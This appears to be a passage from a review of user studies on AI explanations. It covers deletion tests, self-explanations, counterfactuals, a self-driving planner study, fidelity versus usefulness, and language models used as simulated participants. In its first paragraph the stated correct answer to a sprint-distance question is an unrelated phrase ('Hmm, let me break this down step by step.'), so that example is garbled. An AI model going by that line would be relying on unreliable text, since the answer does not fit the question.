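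The answer key has the same weakness as other deletion tests. In one example, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence repeats the distance. One of the four options also states the distance, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the sentence with the distance made little difference, probably because the original problem still contained the number. Someone who chose that sentence may have understood where the information was but failed to predict the effect of deleting it. The study is good evidence that people cannot predict such effects, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning in every sense. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which uses a different measure of importance, reports that the important steps can be identified from the text alone reasonably well in wrong answers, but hardly at all in correct ones.

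In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. They then added GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and asked again. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but the gain is about 15 more correct predictions across 700 questions, which could easily be chance. The explanation always came second, so some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the question twice. Even so, confidence rose a lot while accuracy barely changed, which is a bad result for anyone who relies on ratings.

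Other recent studies found clearer benefits. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the model's decision. Explanations that gave a range of values, such as any income from 32,000 to 45,000 euros, significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value, such as 32,000 euros, did not.

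*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results differ between tasks. It reanalyses two earlier experiments, in which people judged whether a text was deceptive or whether its sentiment was positive. Explanations reliably improved judgements of deception but helped little with sentiment, where they added hardly any information that people did not already have. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a survey of user studies found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. Such differences between tasks may partly explain this inconsistency.

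A study published in *Nature* in 2026 combined faithful explanations with a test on people. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how researchers inserted a module called CW-Net into the software that plans a self-driving car's route. The module converts the planner's activations into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner has to use to choose the route. On a test track, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had detected him. The explanations showed that the planner had missed the cyclist and chosen a path that would have hit him. Only the emergency brake had stopped the car.

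The explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour and improved predictions in a larger online study. This is the most encouraging recent result because the explanation corrected a belief that was plausible, false and dangerous. The design ensures that the concepts affect the route, but not that each concept means exactly what its label suggests.

### Fidelity first or usefulness first

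The cyclist example supports the view that fidelity should come first. An explanation reading "cyclist detected" would have matched the driver's expectations and made him more confident in a car that could not detect cyclists. Without an explanation, he might have stayed cautious. Eoin Kenny, who led the study, told MIT News that in high-stakes settings "it's important that the explanations are not potentially misleading".

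People can succeed at a task even when the explanation they were given is false. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow in the photograph, but a faulty heat map highlights the pine trees behind them. If snow and pines always appear together in the test photographs, people who learn the wrong rule will still predict the classifier's answers perfectly. They will make mistakes only when they see one without the other. A study of usefulness therefore needs test cases in which the likely false rules give different answers from the true one.

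The argument for putting usefulness first is that fidelity is easy to achieve if nobody has to understand the result. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights is entirely faithful but far too complex to help anyone predict what the network will do. Similarly, BagNet's heat maps determine its prediction exactly, but people could hardly use them to work out what it had predicted. If people can't understand an explanation, improving its fidelity score would be a waste of effort.

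How much fidelity matters also depends on whether users can check the result another way. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to decide how to change a model's training data. They could retrain the model and measure its accuracy, so a misleading explanation would mostly have wasted their time. But someone refused a loan usually cannot rerun the lender's model, so if the stated reason is false, they may spend months fixing the wrong problem.

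When people need to know why a model made a decision, an explanation has to be both faithful and usable. It makes sense to test faithfulness first, because a study with people cannot make an unfaithful explanation faithful. Researchers should then test the explanations that pass with their intended users, on a task that resembles those users' real work. Participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues were mostly non-experts recruited online, so these careful studies provide little evidence of how a radiologist or a bird expert would do.

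### Simulated users

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. Sun estimates how useful an explanation is to people by measuring how well it helps a second model predict what the first will do. The time and expertise needed to design a good human study are a bigger obstacle than money. One of the Grad-CAM studies in *HIVE* cost only 70 dollars for 50 participants. A simulated study still needs much of the same design work.

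Kenny and colleagues adapted five published human studies for 14 language models. They wanted to know whether the models would rank explanations in the same order as people, even if the scores themselves differed. Let μ be the average human score for an explanation and ε the model's error on it. The order of explanations i and j is certain to survive if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

In one of the human studies, people scored 63.6 per cent on a test after one kind of explanation and 61.4 per cent after another. A language model simulating these people would still rank the explanations correctly if it scored 20 points too high on both. But if it scored 20 points too high on the better explanation and 23 points too high on the other, its scores would be 83.6 and 84.4 per cent, and the ranking would be wrong. Simulated users are therefore least reliable for ranking explanations that are about equally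 useful to people.

The average rank correlation across models and studies was 0.65. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three items has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order half the time. Some models also did well on one study and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched the human order perfectly in two studies but scored −0.5 in a third. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated users to supplement human studies, not to replace them.

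A language model may also predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's outputs. Half of the test examples were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50 per cent. With only a task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly.

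Hiding the class names caused a different problem. When the classes were called "Class_0" and "Class_1", the best explanation only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing more of the classifier's mistakes. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write out reasoning, so larger models may use explanations better.

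Hong and Roth made the most direct comparison by giving the same questions to people and to a language model. People and the model made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. In the full experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The models could decline to guess, and some of their gain may come from answering more often once they had an explanation. But a researcher who had tested only the models would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

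Simulated users are still useful for finding confusing instructions or choosing which explanations to test on people. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the method that Poché and colleagues examined, also presents them as a way to prepare for human studies. But when the intended user is itself an AI system, such as an automated investigator that searches for hidden behaviours, a test with that system measures usefulness to the real user, though the result may not hold for a person who reads the same explanation.
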